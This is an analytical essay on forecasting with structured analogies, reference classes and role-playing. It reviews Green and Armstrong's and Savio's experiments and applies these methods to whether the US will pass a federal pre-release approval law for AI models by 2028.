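This result supports half of the reply. People with some knowledge of a subject do find analogies with relevant structure, but these did not make up a larger share of the academics' analogies than of the students'. Of the analogies that contained higher-order relations, such as causes, 60% of the academics' and 34% of the students' were more complex, with one such relation nested inside another. But the groups worked on different business cases, so expertise may not explain the difference. The recordings also could not show which better precedents the groups had failed to recall, or whether the advice they gave would have worked.

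Only three of the 82 analogies had no surface likeness to the problem. Bearman and colleagues cite John Sweller's argument that surface likeness is a useful shortcut because problems that look alike often have the same underlying solution. A lobbyist who hears of a new AI bill and remembers last year's, for example, is recalling a case with many of the same legislators and companies. The shortcut is less reliable when no past case closely resembles the new one, as with a federal approval system for AI.

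### The structured-analogies procedure

In Green and Armstrong's procedure, the administrator first writes a short description of the target and a list of its possible outcomes. For the AI question, the outcome is "yes" if, by 31 December 2028, a federal statute requires a federal agency's approval before some general-purpose models can be released. A system that lets a release go ahead unless the agency objects within a set time counts as approval. Executive orders, duties to publish safety plans and outright bans do not count.

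Each expert then works alone and lists as many similar cases as possible, without considering how similar they are. A long list reduces the advantage of whichever case came to mind first, and working alone keeps one confident colleague from influencing the others' lists. Next, the expert notes how each case resembles the target and differs from it, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and matches the case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes listed for the target. Finally, the administrator applies a rule chosen in advance to turn these answers into a forecast. The procedure still cannot use a case that no expert recalls, which is a reason to recruit people with different backgrounds.

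Writing down similarities and differences may not improve the ratings. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler had people judge how well pairs of stories matched, and asked some of them to give reasons. Those who gave reasons rated the matches as sounder overall and were worse at telling good matches from poor ones. The stories were invented, so experts judging real legislation might do better. An administrator could reasonably still collect a quick rating before asking for reasons, and compare it with the rating given afterwards.

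Suppose that one expert lists six cases and gives them the ratings in the table.

| Case | What happened in Congress | Outcome | Similarity to AI question |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Congress passed a law in 1938 that made manufacturers submit evidence of safety before sale. | Yes | 5 |
| Passenger aircraft | Congress passed a law in 1926 that brought in federal airworthiness checks. | Yes | 3 |
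| Medical devices | Congress passed a law in 1976 that requires approval before sale for the riskiest devices. | Yes | 4 |
| Self-driving cars | The House passed a bill in 2017 that did not make sale depend on federal approval, and the Senate never passed it. | No | 8 |
| Human cloning | The House voted for a ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate passed neither bill. | No | 6 |
| Commercial drones | Congress told the aviation regulator in 2012 to make room for drones, which already needed its permission. | No | 4 |

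The expert could defend these ratings. Self-driving cars score highest because the states regulated them before Congress did, and because their software keeps changing after sale. Human cloning resembles advanced AI because people feared a harm that had not yet happened. Aircraft score lowest because much of the aviation industry wanted federal rules in the 1920s, hoping they would win the public's trust.

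Matching the outcomes also requires judgement. Under the 1938 law, a manufacturer could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within a set period, and Congress did not require active approval until 1962. The drug case counts as "yes" only because the same arrangement would count as "yes" under the AI question. Drones count as "no" because Congress did not create the permission requirement in 2012. Another expert might count drones as "yes" on the grounds that operators needed approval, whatever the origin of the requirement.

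### From ratings to a probability

Under Green and Armstrong's rule, the forecast is the outcome of the case the expert rated most similar. Here that case is self-driving cars, so the forecast is "no". If the administrator has to state a probability, one expert's answers give 0% for "yes". If five experts' top cases split four to one, the administrator could forecast 20% for the minority outcome.

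Another rule gives every case a say in proportion to its rating. If *sᵢ* is the similarity rating of case *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the weighted share is

*P* = Σ *sᵢxᵢ* ÷ Σ *sᵢ*.

The three "yes" cases have ratings of 5, 3 and 4, which add up to 12. All six ratings add up to 30, so the forecast is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%.

These rules are points on one scale. Raise each rating to a power *a* before taking the share:

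*P* = Σ *sᵢᵃxᵢ* ÷ Σ *sᵢᵃ*.

When *a* is 0, every case counts equally and the forecast is 50%. The forecast drops to 40% when *a* is 1 and 30% when *a* is 2. As *a* grows further, the top-rated case dominates and the forecast falls towards 0%. The expert's ratings do not determine which power is right, since nobody has established that a case rated 8 deserves twice the weight of a case rated 4.

The top-rated rule works well when one precedent is much closer than the rest, because weighting would dilute it with poor matches. But it is unstable when ratings are close or uncertain. If the expert raises the similarity rating for drugs from 5 to 9, the top-rated forecast jumps from 0% to 100%, while the weighted share rises only from 40% to 47%. The top-rated rule also produces forecasts of 0% or 100%, which the Brier score penalises heavily when they are wrong.

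### Reference classes and small samples

In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster starts with the base rate in a chosen class and only then considers what is special about the target. This method doesn't use similarity ratings. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a procedure of this kind in 1979. If the class is all six technologies, the base rate is three in six, or 50%.

So few cases can produce absurdly confident forecasts. Three successes out of three would imply certainty, although a fourth case could easily fail. A common correction replaces *k* successes in *n* cases with

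(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

The formula, known as Laplace's rule of succession, follows from treating every possible long-run success rate *p* as equally likely before looking at any cases. After *k* successes in *n* cases, the average of *p*, weighted by how well each value explains the record, is

∫ *p*ᵏ⁺¹(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ d*p* ÷ ∫ *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ d*p* = (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The effect is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Three successes in three then give 80%, and none in three gives 20%.

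The choice of class still matters more than the correction. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn pointed out that any single thing belongs to an indefinite number of classes, and that nothing about the thing determines which one is right. A forecaster gets very different answers from the same six technologies by grouping them differently or defining success more strictly.

| Reference class | "Yes" cases | Simple share | Corrected share |
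|---|---|---|---|
| All six technologies | 3 of 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Commercial products (all except human cloning) | 3 of 5 | 60% | 57% |
| Decisions before 1990 (drugs, aircraft, devices) | 3 of 3 | 100% | 80% |
| Decisions after 1990 (self-driving cars, cloning, drones) | 0 of 3 | 0% | 20% |
| All six, counting only laws passed within four years of the first bill | 0 of 6 | 0% | 12.5% |

Someone who wanted a high forecast could defend using the older cases by pointing out that Congress knows how to regulate dangerous products, while someone who wanted a low one could reply that Congress has become less willing to create new approval systems. Both arguments are reasonable, and the table has too few cases, three on each side, to show which is right. A forecaster can at least choose the reference class before looking up the outcomes, and report the results for other plausible classes.

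The last row matters most because the AI question has a deadline, whereas in the other rows a law counts as a success however long it took. In December 2024, senators introduced a bill for federal review of frontier AI models before release, so Congress will have had about four years by the end of 2028. None of the three successes would have met a four-year deadline. The drug law passed five years after the first bill to replace the old law was introduced in 1933. Aviation bills had been before Congress for several years by 1926, and presidents had asked for legislation on medical devices since the 1960s.

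This row also depends on how the cases are coded. The 1933 drug bill did not require manufacturers to submit evidence before sale. Legislators added that rule after a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in the autumn of 1937. If we measure from when the rule first appeared, the drug law took less than a year, and the corrected share rises from 12.5% to 25%.

The correction strongly affects the estimate when there are no successes. It assumes that success and failure were equally likely to begin with, which is a high starting estimate for a major federal law with a deadline. If the correction instead adds one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures, no successes in six cases gives 1 ÷ 16, or about 6%.

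A forecaster could also use a very large class, such as all bills introduced in Congress. This class provides plenty of data, but its cases have little in common with the target. About 2% of the bills introduced in recent Congresses have become law. That is the chance for a typical bill, but the forecaster needs the chance that any suitable bill will pass. If ten independent bills each had a 2% chance, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Rival bills on one subject are not independent, since the same objection can block them all. Congress also often inserts the text of a failed bill into a larger package, such as the annual defence bill.

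### AI legislation in December 2026

US states have regulated AI before the federal government, as they did with self-driving cars. The Paypers, a trade publication, set out the main laws in *New York RAISE Act* in November 2026. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York will require the largest developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* in July 2026.

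These laws rely on disclosure, incident reports and audits, not on a regulator's permission before release. They could still help a federal approval law pass, because companies facing different rules in each state may prefer one national standard. But the companies could ask Congress for a national disclosure rule instead, and the question would then resolve as "no".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November 2026 article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban is stricter than the approval system the question requires but doesn't meet that requirement, so the bill would count only if it also let developers release some models with the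 new department's permission. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would not count either. The history of human cloning legislation is a reason for caution, since widespread alarm and two House votes for a ban did not produce a statute.

The November midterms are better evidence for "yes". Democrats won both houses by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. His term runs until January 2029, so he can veto any bill passed before the question's deadline, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override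 him.

A divided government could still pass the law. In 1976 a Democratic Congress passed the medical device law and Gerald Ford, a Republican, signed it. An expert who thinks the midterms have made AI's situation more like that one might raise the rating for medical devices from 4 to 7. The weighted share would then rise from 40% to 45%, a modest change for such an important event. But 40% was too high a starting point for a law with a deadline. A forecaster who starts at 12.5% because of the slow record can raise the figure for the election result and lower it for the president's veto.

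A disaster could matter more than either. Congress passed the drug law less than a year after the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide. It passed the medical device law about two years after the maker of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that had injured many women, stopped selling it in the United States. But it did not require federal approval for self-driving cars after a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two laws after three accidents give a corrected share of 60%, though the accidents differed greatly in scale and a forecaster might easily overlook others that led to no law.

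If the chance of a law is 60% after an AI disaster and 12.5% without one, and a disaster has a 20% chance of happening in time, the overall forecast is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.22.

The chance of a disaster is the least certain number in that sum, and its timing also matters. Congress took about eight months to pass the 1938 law even though it was already discussing a drug bill, so a disaster in the autumn of 2028 would probably come too late.

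## Tests against unaided experts on real conflicts

Turning past cases into a probability is worth the effort only if the result is more accurate than an expert's unaided judgement. Kesten Green, a New Zealand researcher, and J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested this in work published between 2002 and 2007. Unaided experts, experts using structured analogies, game theorists, and students playing the parties' roles worked on the same eight real conflicts, each with a list of three to six possible decisions.

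Three of the conflicts were pay disputes, involving nurses, American football players and a single employee of a students' association. Another three were commercial and involved a hostile takeover bid, the appliance maker's supermarket plan, and a manufacturer's decision about how many new plants to buy. The last two were the artists' sit-in and a quarrel between two states over a river.

### A dam and a takeover

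In the river dispute, set in June 1975, "Midistan" has a new dam upstream of "Deltaland", whose farmers depend on the water. Military coups brought both governments to power, both have moved troops to the border, and Deltaland has threatened to bomb the dam. A wealthy neighbour calls their ministers to a meeting. The forecaster has to predict whether Midistan will release more water, Deltaland will bomb the dam, or Deltaland will declare war. The case is a disguised version of a real dispute over the Euphrates between Syria (Midistan) and Iraq (Deltaland), mediated by Saudi Arabia, in which Syria released more water (Green, 2005, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*).

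In the takeover case, "Expander" offers $43 a share for "Localville", a smaller telephone company whose shares had been trading around $30. Localville's board refuses. It wants to sell only its mobile business, which Expander has already declined to buy separately. The bid might fail completely, succeed at about $43, succeed at a much higher price, or end with Expander buying only the mobile business. Expander was Alltel and Localville was CenturyTel, and Alltel bought only the mobile business.

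Green and Armstrong print a completed questionnaire for this case that shows how the method can go wrong. The expert listed a bank takeover, rated 8 out of 10 for similarity, that had succeeded at the offer price. The expert also listed a merger of government agencies, rated 4, which pointed to a higher price, and a merger of two facilities, rated 3, which pointed to the sale of the mobile business alone. The rule is to forecast the outcome of the top-rated case, so the forecast was wrong, although the expert had thought of a case with the right outcome.

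### Scores for four methods

In their 2007 article, Green and Armstrong report that unaided experts' forecasts were right 32% of the time and forecasts using structured analogies 46%. The table shows the figures for each conflict from the 2004 version of that paper, alongside Green's 2005 results for game theorists and role-players. The averages give each conflict equal weight.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies | Game theorists | Role-playing students |
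|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover bid | 25% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Artists' sit-in | 17% | 10% | 27% | 6% | 29% |
| Football players' pay | 25% | 18% | 57% | 29% | 60% |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% | 43% | 60% |
| New plants | 33% | 36% | 38% | 22% | 59% |
| Supermarket plan | 33% | 38% | 50% | 23% | 75% |
| River dispute | 33% | 50% | 92% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 73% | 57% | 50% | 82% |
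| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% | 31% | 62% |
| Number of forecasts | – | 106 | 97 | 101 | 105 |

For his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green (2003) collected forecasts from 41 experts working alone, who made 60 with structured analogies and 96 without them. Seven more experts forecast only in collaboration with others. Further email appeals later brought the total to 66 experts. Only about 1.3% of the people on the mailing lists he contacted took part.

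Most of the gain from analogies came from experts who found more than one. Those who found only one were right 38% of the time, hardly better than the 34% for those who looked and found none. Those who found two or more were right 56% of the time, and accuracy reached 60% when they also had direct experience of the closest analogy.

Collaboration did not make the experts more accurate. Those who discussed the cases with other people were right 42% of the time, compared with 44% for those who worked alone. This was despite the collaborators spending longer on the task and having a median of 14 years' experience in conflict management, compared with the solo experts' 5.

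Green and Armstrong tried other ways to get a forecast from the same answers. When the experts made the final choice themselves, they were right 42% of the time. Four rules that pooled all 210 analogies, by counting them or weighting them by similarity, scored 39% or 40%. Green and Armstrong chose the top-rated rule before they tested its accuracy, so the scores did not influence their choice.

### How little expertise added

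*Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) compared the 106 unaided expert forecasts with 169 by students. The experts were right 32% of the time and the students 29%. Audiences at Green and Armstrong's talks had expected 45% for experts and 30% for students. Experts with less than five years' experience in conflict management were right 36% of the time, compared with 29% for those with more.

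Green and Armstrong's explanation is that experts seldom get the feedback they need to improve. Conflicts can last for years, each one looks new, and an adversary may leak false information about what happened. A decision-maker who acts on a forecast may also prevent the outcome it predicted, which makes a good forecast look wrong.

The same paper reports a test of an easy substitute for real precedents. Fifty-two students read some of the conflicts. Half picked or rated the possible decisions in the usual way, while the others imagined 100 similar situations and estimated how many would end in each decision. Both groups were right 33% of the time. Prompting people to think about a class of cases did not help when, unlike Kahneman's colleague, they had no real cases to remember.

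Game theorists study how rivals respond to each other, which might help them forecast conflicts. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) found that 21 game theorists, who made 99 forecasts on six conflicts, were more accurate than people using unaided judgement. In a comment on that experiment, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong warned that the advantage might be illusory because some features of the design favoured game theory. He also left out one of the six conflicts because its parties did not interact. On the other five, the game theorists were right 28% of the time and students using unaided judgement 27%.

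Green then added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. Across all eight conflicts, the game theorists were right 31% of the time, as were the students. This tested game theorists more than game theory, since Green found no evidence that any of them had built a formal model. Game theorists who had to write down each side's options and payoffs might do better.

### Whether the gap could be chance

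The calculations under this heading and the next are the writer's own, based on the published percentages and counts. Start by treating all 203 expert forecasts as independent. If the two methods were equally accurate, the pooled share of correct forecasts would be about 39%, and the size of the gap relative to its expected random variation would be

*z* = (0.46 − 0.32) ÷ √[0.39 × 0.61 × (1/97 + 1/106)] ≈ 2.0.

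A gap at least this large, in either direction, would turn up by chance about 4% of the time.

But the forecasts are not independent. The 66 experts made about three forecasts each, and everyone who worked on the same conflict read the same account and was scored against the same answer. If an account happens to suggest the true outcome, most of its readers will be right. Structured analogies were right 92% of the time on the river conflict and 8% on the takeover. Had Iraq bombed the dam in 1975, the method's average over the eight conflicts would have been about 35% instead of 46%, even if no expert had reasoned differently.

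It is safer to treat each conflict as one observation. In the order of the table, structured analogies lead unaided judgement by 8, 17, 39, 5, 2, 12 and 42 percentage points, and trail by 16 on the nurses. These differences add up to 109. If the method made no difference, each one would have been as likely to favour either side, which gives 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of plus and minus signs. Only 11 of them produce a total of 109 or more, so

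11 ÷ 256 = 0.043.

This matches the probability of 0.04 that Green and Armstrong report from the same test. It counts only results in favour of structured analogies, because they had predicted that direction. If analogies could just as well have made forecasts worse, the probability doubles to about 9%. The corresponding 95% interval for the average gain runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 30, using the *t* distribution.

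The result also depends heavily on two conflicts. Without the river and football-player conflicts, structured analogies averaged 36% and unaided experts 31%. The method still did better on seven of the eight conflicts, so it probably helps, but the experiment cannot show whether the usual gain is closer to 5 percentage points or 25.

### Who was in each group

Green did not assign experts to methods at random, so a difference in accuracy between methods may reflect a difference between the people who used them. He and Armstrong thought random assignment unnecessary because they wanted people for their expertise and not as a sample of a larger population. But random assignment is also meant to make the groups alike in everything except the method.

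The way Green and Armstrong sorted the answers adds to this problem. Of the 106 forecasts they counted as unaided, 44 came from experts whom Green had asked for analogies but who could think of none. Green and Armstrong reply that these experts were slightly more accurate than the rest of the unaided group, so including them reduced the measured advantage of structured analogies. This is true on average, but these experts made all eight of the unaided forecasts on the takeover and the river. The largest gain in the table, 42 points on the river, therefore comes from comparing experts who found an analogy with experts who had the same instructions and found none.

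A fairer comparison includes everyone Green asked for analogies, whether or not they found any, and uses only the six conflicts that unaided experts also forecast. Based on the rounded percentages, the experts asked for analogies were right about 43% of the time and the unaided experts about 32%, which reduces the gain from 14 points to 11. Excluding people who found no analogies therefore does not explain most of the advantage, although the two groups may still have differed in other ways.

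The 60% figure is less secure because it rests on 23 forecasts, fewer than three per conflict on average. Also, people who can recall two similar conflicts, one from their own lives, may forecast such conflicts better whatever method they use. General experience does not seem to explain such an advantage, since experts who rated themselves as more experienced with similar conflicts were less accurate than those who rated themselves lower. But knowledge of a particular kind of dispute, or willingness to work hard on the questionnaire, could improve forecasts, and those ratings may not measure either.

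One comparison of forecasts from the same experts favours the method. In 22 cases, experts made a final choice that contradicted the analogies they had just listed. Their own choices were right 25% of the time, while the rule applied to their analogies was right 45% of the time. The difference amounts to a handful of forecasts. A stronger test would take experts who can name at least two analogies and randomly assign some of them to use the rule.

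### Recognised cases and disputed answers

Experts who recognised a conflict would be remembering its outcome rather than forecasting it, so Green asked whether they recognised it and removed eight responses from people who identified a case correctly. That check would miss anyone with only a vague memory of a case. The description of the football dispute named the National Football League, the union's director and the year, 1982. Unaided experts were right about that dispute only 18% of the time, so memory alone did not help them much, but searching for similar strikes may have helped experts remember the outcome.

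The search could also bring in knowledge that no forecaster had at the time, because the instructions did not limit experts to cases earlier than the target. Someone answering in 2003 could have used the 1994 baseball strike to predict the 1982 football strike.

Even the right answer to the football question is debatable. The 1982 strike cut each team's regular season from 16 games to nine, so teams missed slightly under half their games, and the long strike option required them to miss at least half. Yet Green told the people who rated the options that the players had been on strike for most of the regular season, and one of them gave the long strike 10 out of 10 and the medium one 8. If the other raters agreed, experts who predicted a medium strike got no credit, even though that answer fits the number of missed games better.

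The five raters agreed only modestly, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. In three of the conflicts, no option received a median rating of 10, so there was no option that most raters thought fully described what had happened. Green also scored the forecasts by how useful they would have been, which gives partial credit for a near miss. Role-playing still beat the game theorists, by 6.6 to 4.3 on a ten-point scale, while picking at random would have scored 4.1. He did not publish this comparison for structured analogies in that article.

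### Armstrong's case against significance tests

Armstrong would have objected to giving the 4% and 9% figures much weight. He argued in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting* (2007) that such tests damage research even when done correctly, because readers confuse statistical significance with importance and dismiss useful findings that miss an arbitrary threshold. He wanted researchers to report effect sizes, confidence intervals and replications. By that standard, a gain of 14 points is large enough to matter to anyone facing a strike or a war, and ignoring it because the probability was 9% instead of 5% would be foolish.

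This is a good reason not to dismiss structured analogies. But the confidence interval that Armstrong preferred includes zero gain, so it leaves much the same doubt as the test. More forecasts on the same eight conflicts would not narrow the interval much, because most of the uncertainty comes from how the method's advantage varies between conflicts. Green and Armstrong called for research on additional situations.

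### Why role-playing did better

In simulated interaction, people read a description of the conflict, play the parties involved and negotiate until they reach a decision, which becomes the forecast. For the river dispute, the roles are a foreign minister and a general from each side and a minister from the mediating state. Green's thesis reports that 492 participants produced 105 forecasts, an average of between four and five people per forecast.

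Those students were right 62% of the time. Green also took the most common decision in each conflict's simulations as a single forecast, and these forecasts were right for seven of the eight conflicts. The same procedure applied to the game theorists' forecasts was right for three. Role-playing also beat structured analogies on every conflict except the river, by 16 points on average. By the sign-pattern calculation above, only 3 of 256 patterns, about 1%, would favour role-playing that strongly. The evidence that role-playing beats analogy is therefore stronger than the evidence that analogy beats unaided judgement, although it comes from the same eight conflicts and the groups again differed in more than their method.

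A likely reason is that a negotiation has too many moves and countermoves for one person to follow in their head. Role-players do not have to predict the other side's reply, because another person gives it. Imagining the parties' positions does not seem to be enough. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* describes a later experiment by Green and Armstrong in which people imagined themselves in each role without acting it out, and their forecasts did not improve.

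The students needed no knowledge of past disputes. They did better than experts with precedents because they were placed in the parties' situation. This fits the idea that forecasters can get much of the information they need from the parties' incentives and circumstances. It also suggests that people are similar enough in disposition for students to stand in for ministers and company chairmen, at least for decisions of this kind.

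### Negotiations over AI

The outcomes of all eight conflicts depended on decisions by people with competing interests, so the conflicts resemble negotiations over AI, such as the talks between Washington and Beijing about who will staff their incident channel. A forecaster could assign four players the roles of a diplomat and a security official from each government, describe the promises made at the September summit, and have them decide whether each government will name an office to staff the channel. Ten groups would need 40 people and an afternoon. If seven of the groups named the offices, that result would be a better starting point for a forecast than the analogy with the 1963 hotline.

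The 62% may not carry over to the incident channel. Green compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended, so he could include something close to the real outcome. Anyone who writes a list for the incident channel does not yet know the outcome and may leave out what the governments eventually do. Officials in Beijing also work under instructions that outsiders cannot see, and a player who guesses them wrongly may negotiate towards the wrong result.

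Role-playing is less suited to forecasting a bill whose fate depends on hundreds of legislators and an election, though a forecaster could still simulate the last round of bargaining between congressional leaders and the White House. A forecaster predicting the effect of a rule may have no negotiation to act out. For example, how far chip controls slow China's progress depends on engineering, smuggling and investment as well as officials' decisions, so a forecaster has more reason to look at what earlier export controls achieved.

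## Tests on government policies and large projects

Policy designers often look for a place where something similar has worked. *Analogical reasoning and evidence transfer in evidence-based policy* (2025) describes the inference that an intervention that succeeded once is likely to succeed again. A forecaster who uses earlier export controls to judge how far chip controls will slow China's AI reasons in much the same way. In the experiments closest to that question, people predicted how many students would buy a subsidised laptop, or how many drivers would scrap an old car for a reward.

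Most of these outcomes are quantities, so researchers scored forecasts by how far they were from the result. Most of the experiments used semi-structured analogies, in which participants made the final forecast themselves.

### Car schemes and laptop subsidies

Savio (2010), in *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies*, ran five experiments on real policies, leaving out country names and dates so that participants would not recognise the policies. Experiments I and II used an American tax credit for hybrid cars, European car taxes linked to carbon emissions, and a Greek subsidy for students' laptops. Experiments IV and V used three schemes that rewarded people for scrapping old cars. Experiment III only tested the new materials.

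For each policy, Savio divided the average error of the people who used analogies by the average error of those who used unaided judgement. He then multiplied the three ratios together and took the cube root. A result below 1 means that the people who used analogies had smaller errors overall.

| Experiment | Participants | Policies | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 31 business undergraduates | Hybrid cars, car taxes, laptops | 1.01 |
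| II | 8 staff of a European institution's environment department | Hybrid cars, car taxes, laptops | 1.22 |
| IV | Postgraduates trained in forecasting | Car scrappage | 0.99 |
| V | 10 experts on transport, energy or climate policy | Car scrappage | 0.93 |

Students did almost equally well with the two methods in experiments I and IV. The officials in experiment II did worse with analogies, but each group had only four officials. For experiment V, Savio contacted more than 90 people, chosen by their job titles and employers, to find ten who would take part.

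The advantage of analogies in experiment V depends on how one averages the errors. The ratios were 0.62 for the Canadian scheme, 0.80 for the French and 1.64 for the American, and

(0.62 × 0.80 × 1.64)^(1/3) ≈ 0.93.

Measured in percentage points, however, the experts who used analogies were off by an average of 14.0 and the unaided experts by 11.2. The cube root gives each scheme's ratio equal weight, so the large errors on the American scheme don't dominate the result. Both averages are reasonable, but they favor different methods, so the results don't show much of an advantage for using analogies.

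### Experts and governments

Savio also compared the experts with the governments that ran the schemes. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Scheme and quantity | Outcome | Government | Unaided experts | Experts with analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: eligible old cars scrapped in seven months | 0.375% | 0.35 | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| France: share of new cars registered through the scheme in five months | 19.5% | 7.9 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
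| United States: share of the $3 billion budget spent in four months | 93% | 59.7 | 19.8 | 32.4 |

Both groups of experts were more accurate than the French and American governments, but some of the governments' figures were not forecasts made for these periods. Savio scaled down the French government's full-year forecast by assuming steady sales. He thought the full-year forecast was close, because it implied a 28% share and the actual share after a year was 26.5%. But the 28% comes from dividing a year's expected sales under the scheme by only five months of registrations. The government expected 250,000 car sales under the scheme, and there were 600,000.

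The American comparison is also unfair to the government. Congress first gave the scheme $1 billion, then added $2 billion in August 2009 because buyers had nearly used up the money. The government's "forecast" of $1 billion may have been the original budget. The experts read a description that gave the full $3 billion budget, so they could have guessed that the scheme had been popular.

In the Canadian test, analogies cut the experts' error by 38%, but this gain was of little use because they still missed by an average of about 195,000 cars when drivers had scrapped only 15,000. Litsa, Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos (2012), in *Forecasting the Success of Governmental "Incentivized" Initiatives*, also found large errors in forecasts for a European scheme to replace old air conditioners. They concluded that structured analogies were useful for policy making, although every method they tried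 produced considerable errors.

Each group had five experts, so one person's error could decide a comparison. On the American scheme, the experts with analogies missed by 6, 7, 23, 58 and 68 points. If the expert who missed by 68 had missed by 5, the two groups would have tied. That expert had recalled more analogies than anyone else. Across the group, Savio found no link between the number of analogies and accuracy, whereas Green and Armstrong did find one in their conflict experiments.

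Expertise seemed to matter more here than it had for conflicts. The postgraduates in experiment IV missed by 33 points unaided and 37 with analogies, roughly three times the experts' errors. Savio's explanation is that people can learn this kind of forecasting by studying earlier schemes and their results. But scrappage schemes were in the news throughout 2009, and the experts answered after the forecast periods had ended, so some may have partly remembered the results without recognising the disguised descriptions.

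### Whether experts should obey their analogies

Savio concluded that experts would forecast better if they followed their own analogies. In experiments IV and V, participants also chose one of five bands for each outcome, and he compared that choice with the band of the case they had rated most similar. His best evidence comes from the French scheme, where the case rated most similar was in the right band for four of the five experts, but two of those four chose the next band up.

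The results for all three schemes do not support the conclusion. The closest analogy gave the right band 8 times out of 15, while the experts' own choices were right 9 times. If the experts had always followed the closest analogy, they would have gained two correct answers on the French scheme and lost three on the others.

Savio also found that forecasts missed by 5 points on average when the expert's closest analogy gave the right band and by 24 when it did not. This gap mostly reflects how hard the American scheme was to predict. Every expert's closest analogy was wrong for that scheme, which also produced the largest errors. Only two forecasts for the Canadian and French schemes had a wrong closest analogy, both from the same expert, and they missed by about 4 points.

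Bands are also a crude test of accuracy. Two of the experts who chose the wrong band for France missed the true figure by only 1.5 points, while one who chose the right band missed by 9.5. In the conflict experiments, experts who overruled their analogies usually did worse than the rule, but the evidence doesn't show that experts should always follow the rule when they forecast quantities.

### Why few useful cases came to mind

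The officials in experiment II struggled to think of any similar policies. Those they did recall had low similarity ratings, and they did not know how the policies had turned out. Savio offered four explanations:

- The descriptions were short and vague. Hiding the country also hid its politics and culture, which might have reminded someone of a similar case.
- A policy's result is harder to remember than the result of a conflict. Many people recall who won a strike, but few recall what percentage of households took up a grant.
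- Background may have affected how people approached the task. Officials from southern Europe were more comfortable with it and more accurate than those from the north.
- Most of the officials worked on subjects such as nature and biodiversity, so they knew few comparable schemes.

The last explanation seemed the most important to Savio, so he recruited specialists for experiment V. He also redesigned the form so that participants could match each past case to a band instead of recalling an exact figure.

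Even the specialists had trouble with the American scheme. Savio suspected that they had chosen analogies for the Canadian and French schemes, where the question was about shares of cars, and reused them when the question changed to the share of a budget. They may also have been tired, since he had asked everyone to take the cases in the same order. An administrator could check both ideas by varying the order.

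### Two digital policies

In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues tested more methods on two policies of an EU country. One policy, probably the Greek subsidy that Savio had used, offered students up to €400 towards a laptop. The other gave parents free training in internet safety, a certification exam and two months of broadband. The researchers invited 300 specialists in digital policy, forecasting or information technology, and 55 took part.

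Twenty experts used unaided judgement and 20 used semi-structured analogies. Ten took part in a Delphi exercise, in which experts forecast anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The remaining five, the interaction group, discussed the questions face to face until they agreed on each forecast. The table gives average errors in percentage points unless otherwise noted.

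| Quantity | Outcome | Unaided | Analogies | Delphi | Interaction group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible students who bought a laptop | 87.0% | 10.1 | 11.9 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Weeks until half the eligible students had joined | 3.5 weeks | 7.5 weeks | 5.1 weeks | 3.9 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| Eligible parents who received training | 52.2% | 24.5 | 21.3 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Eligible parents who gained the certificate | 31.3% | 17.6 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 11.3 |
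| Eligible parents who took the broadband | 15.0% | 21.9 | 28.6 | 25.0 | 15.1 |
| Average error as a share of the outcome | – | 95.0% | 87.0% | 69.4% | 43.3% |

By the measure in the last row, error fell by 8.4% with analogies, 27% with Delphi and 54.4% with the interaction group. The gain from analogies depends entirely on the question about weeks. On the other four questions, the average error was 72% with analogies and 65% unaided. Measured in percentage points, the errors on those four questions were almost equal, at 18.9 and 18.5 respectively.

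Nikolopoulos and colleagues also divided the experts into high and low expertise, using a self-rating and years of work in the field. Recalculating the last row for each group gives an average error among the less expert of 125% unaided and 86% with analogies. Among the more expert, it was 59% unaided and 89% with analogies. The researchers concluded the opposite, that analogies do better against unaided judgement as expertise rises.

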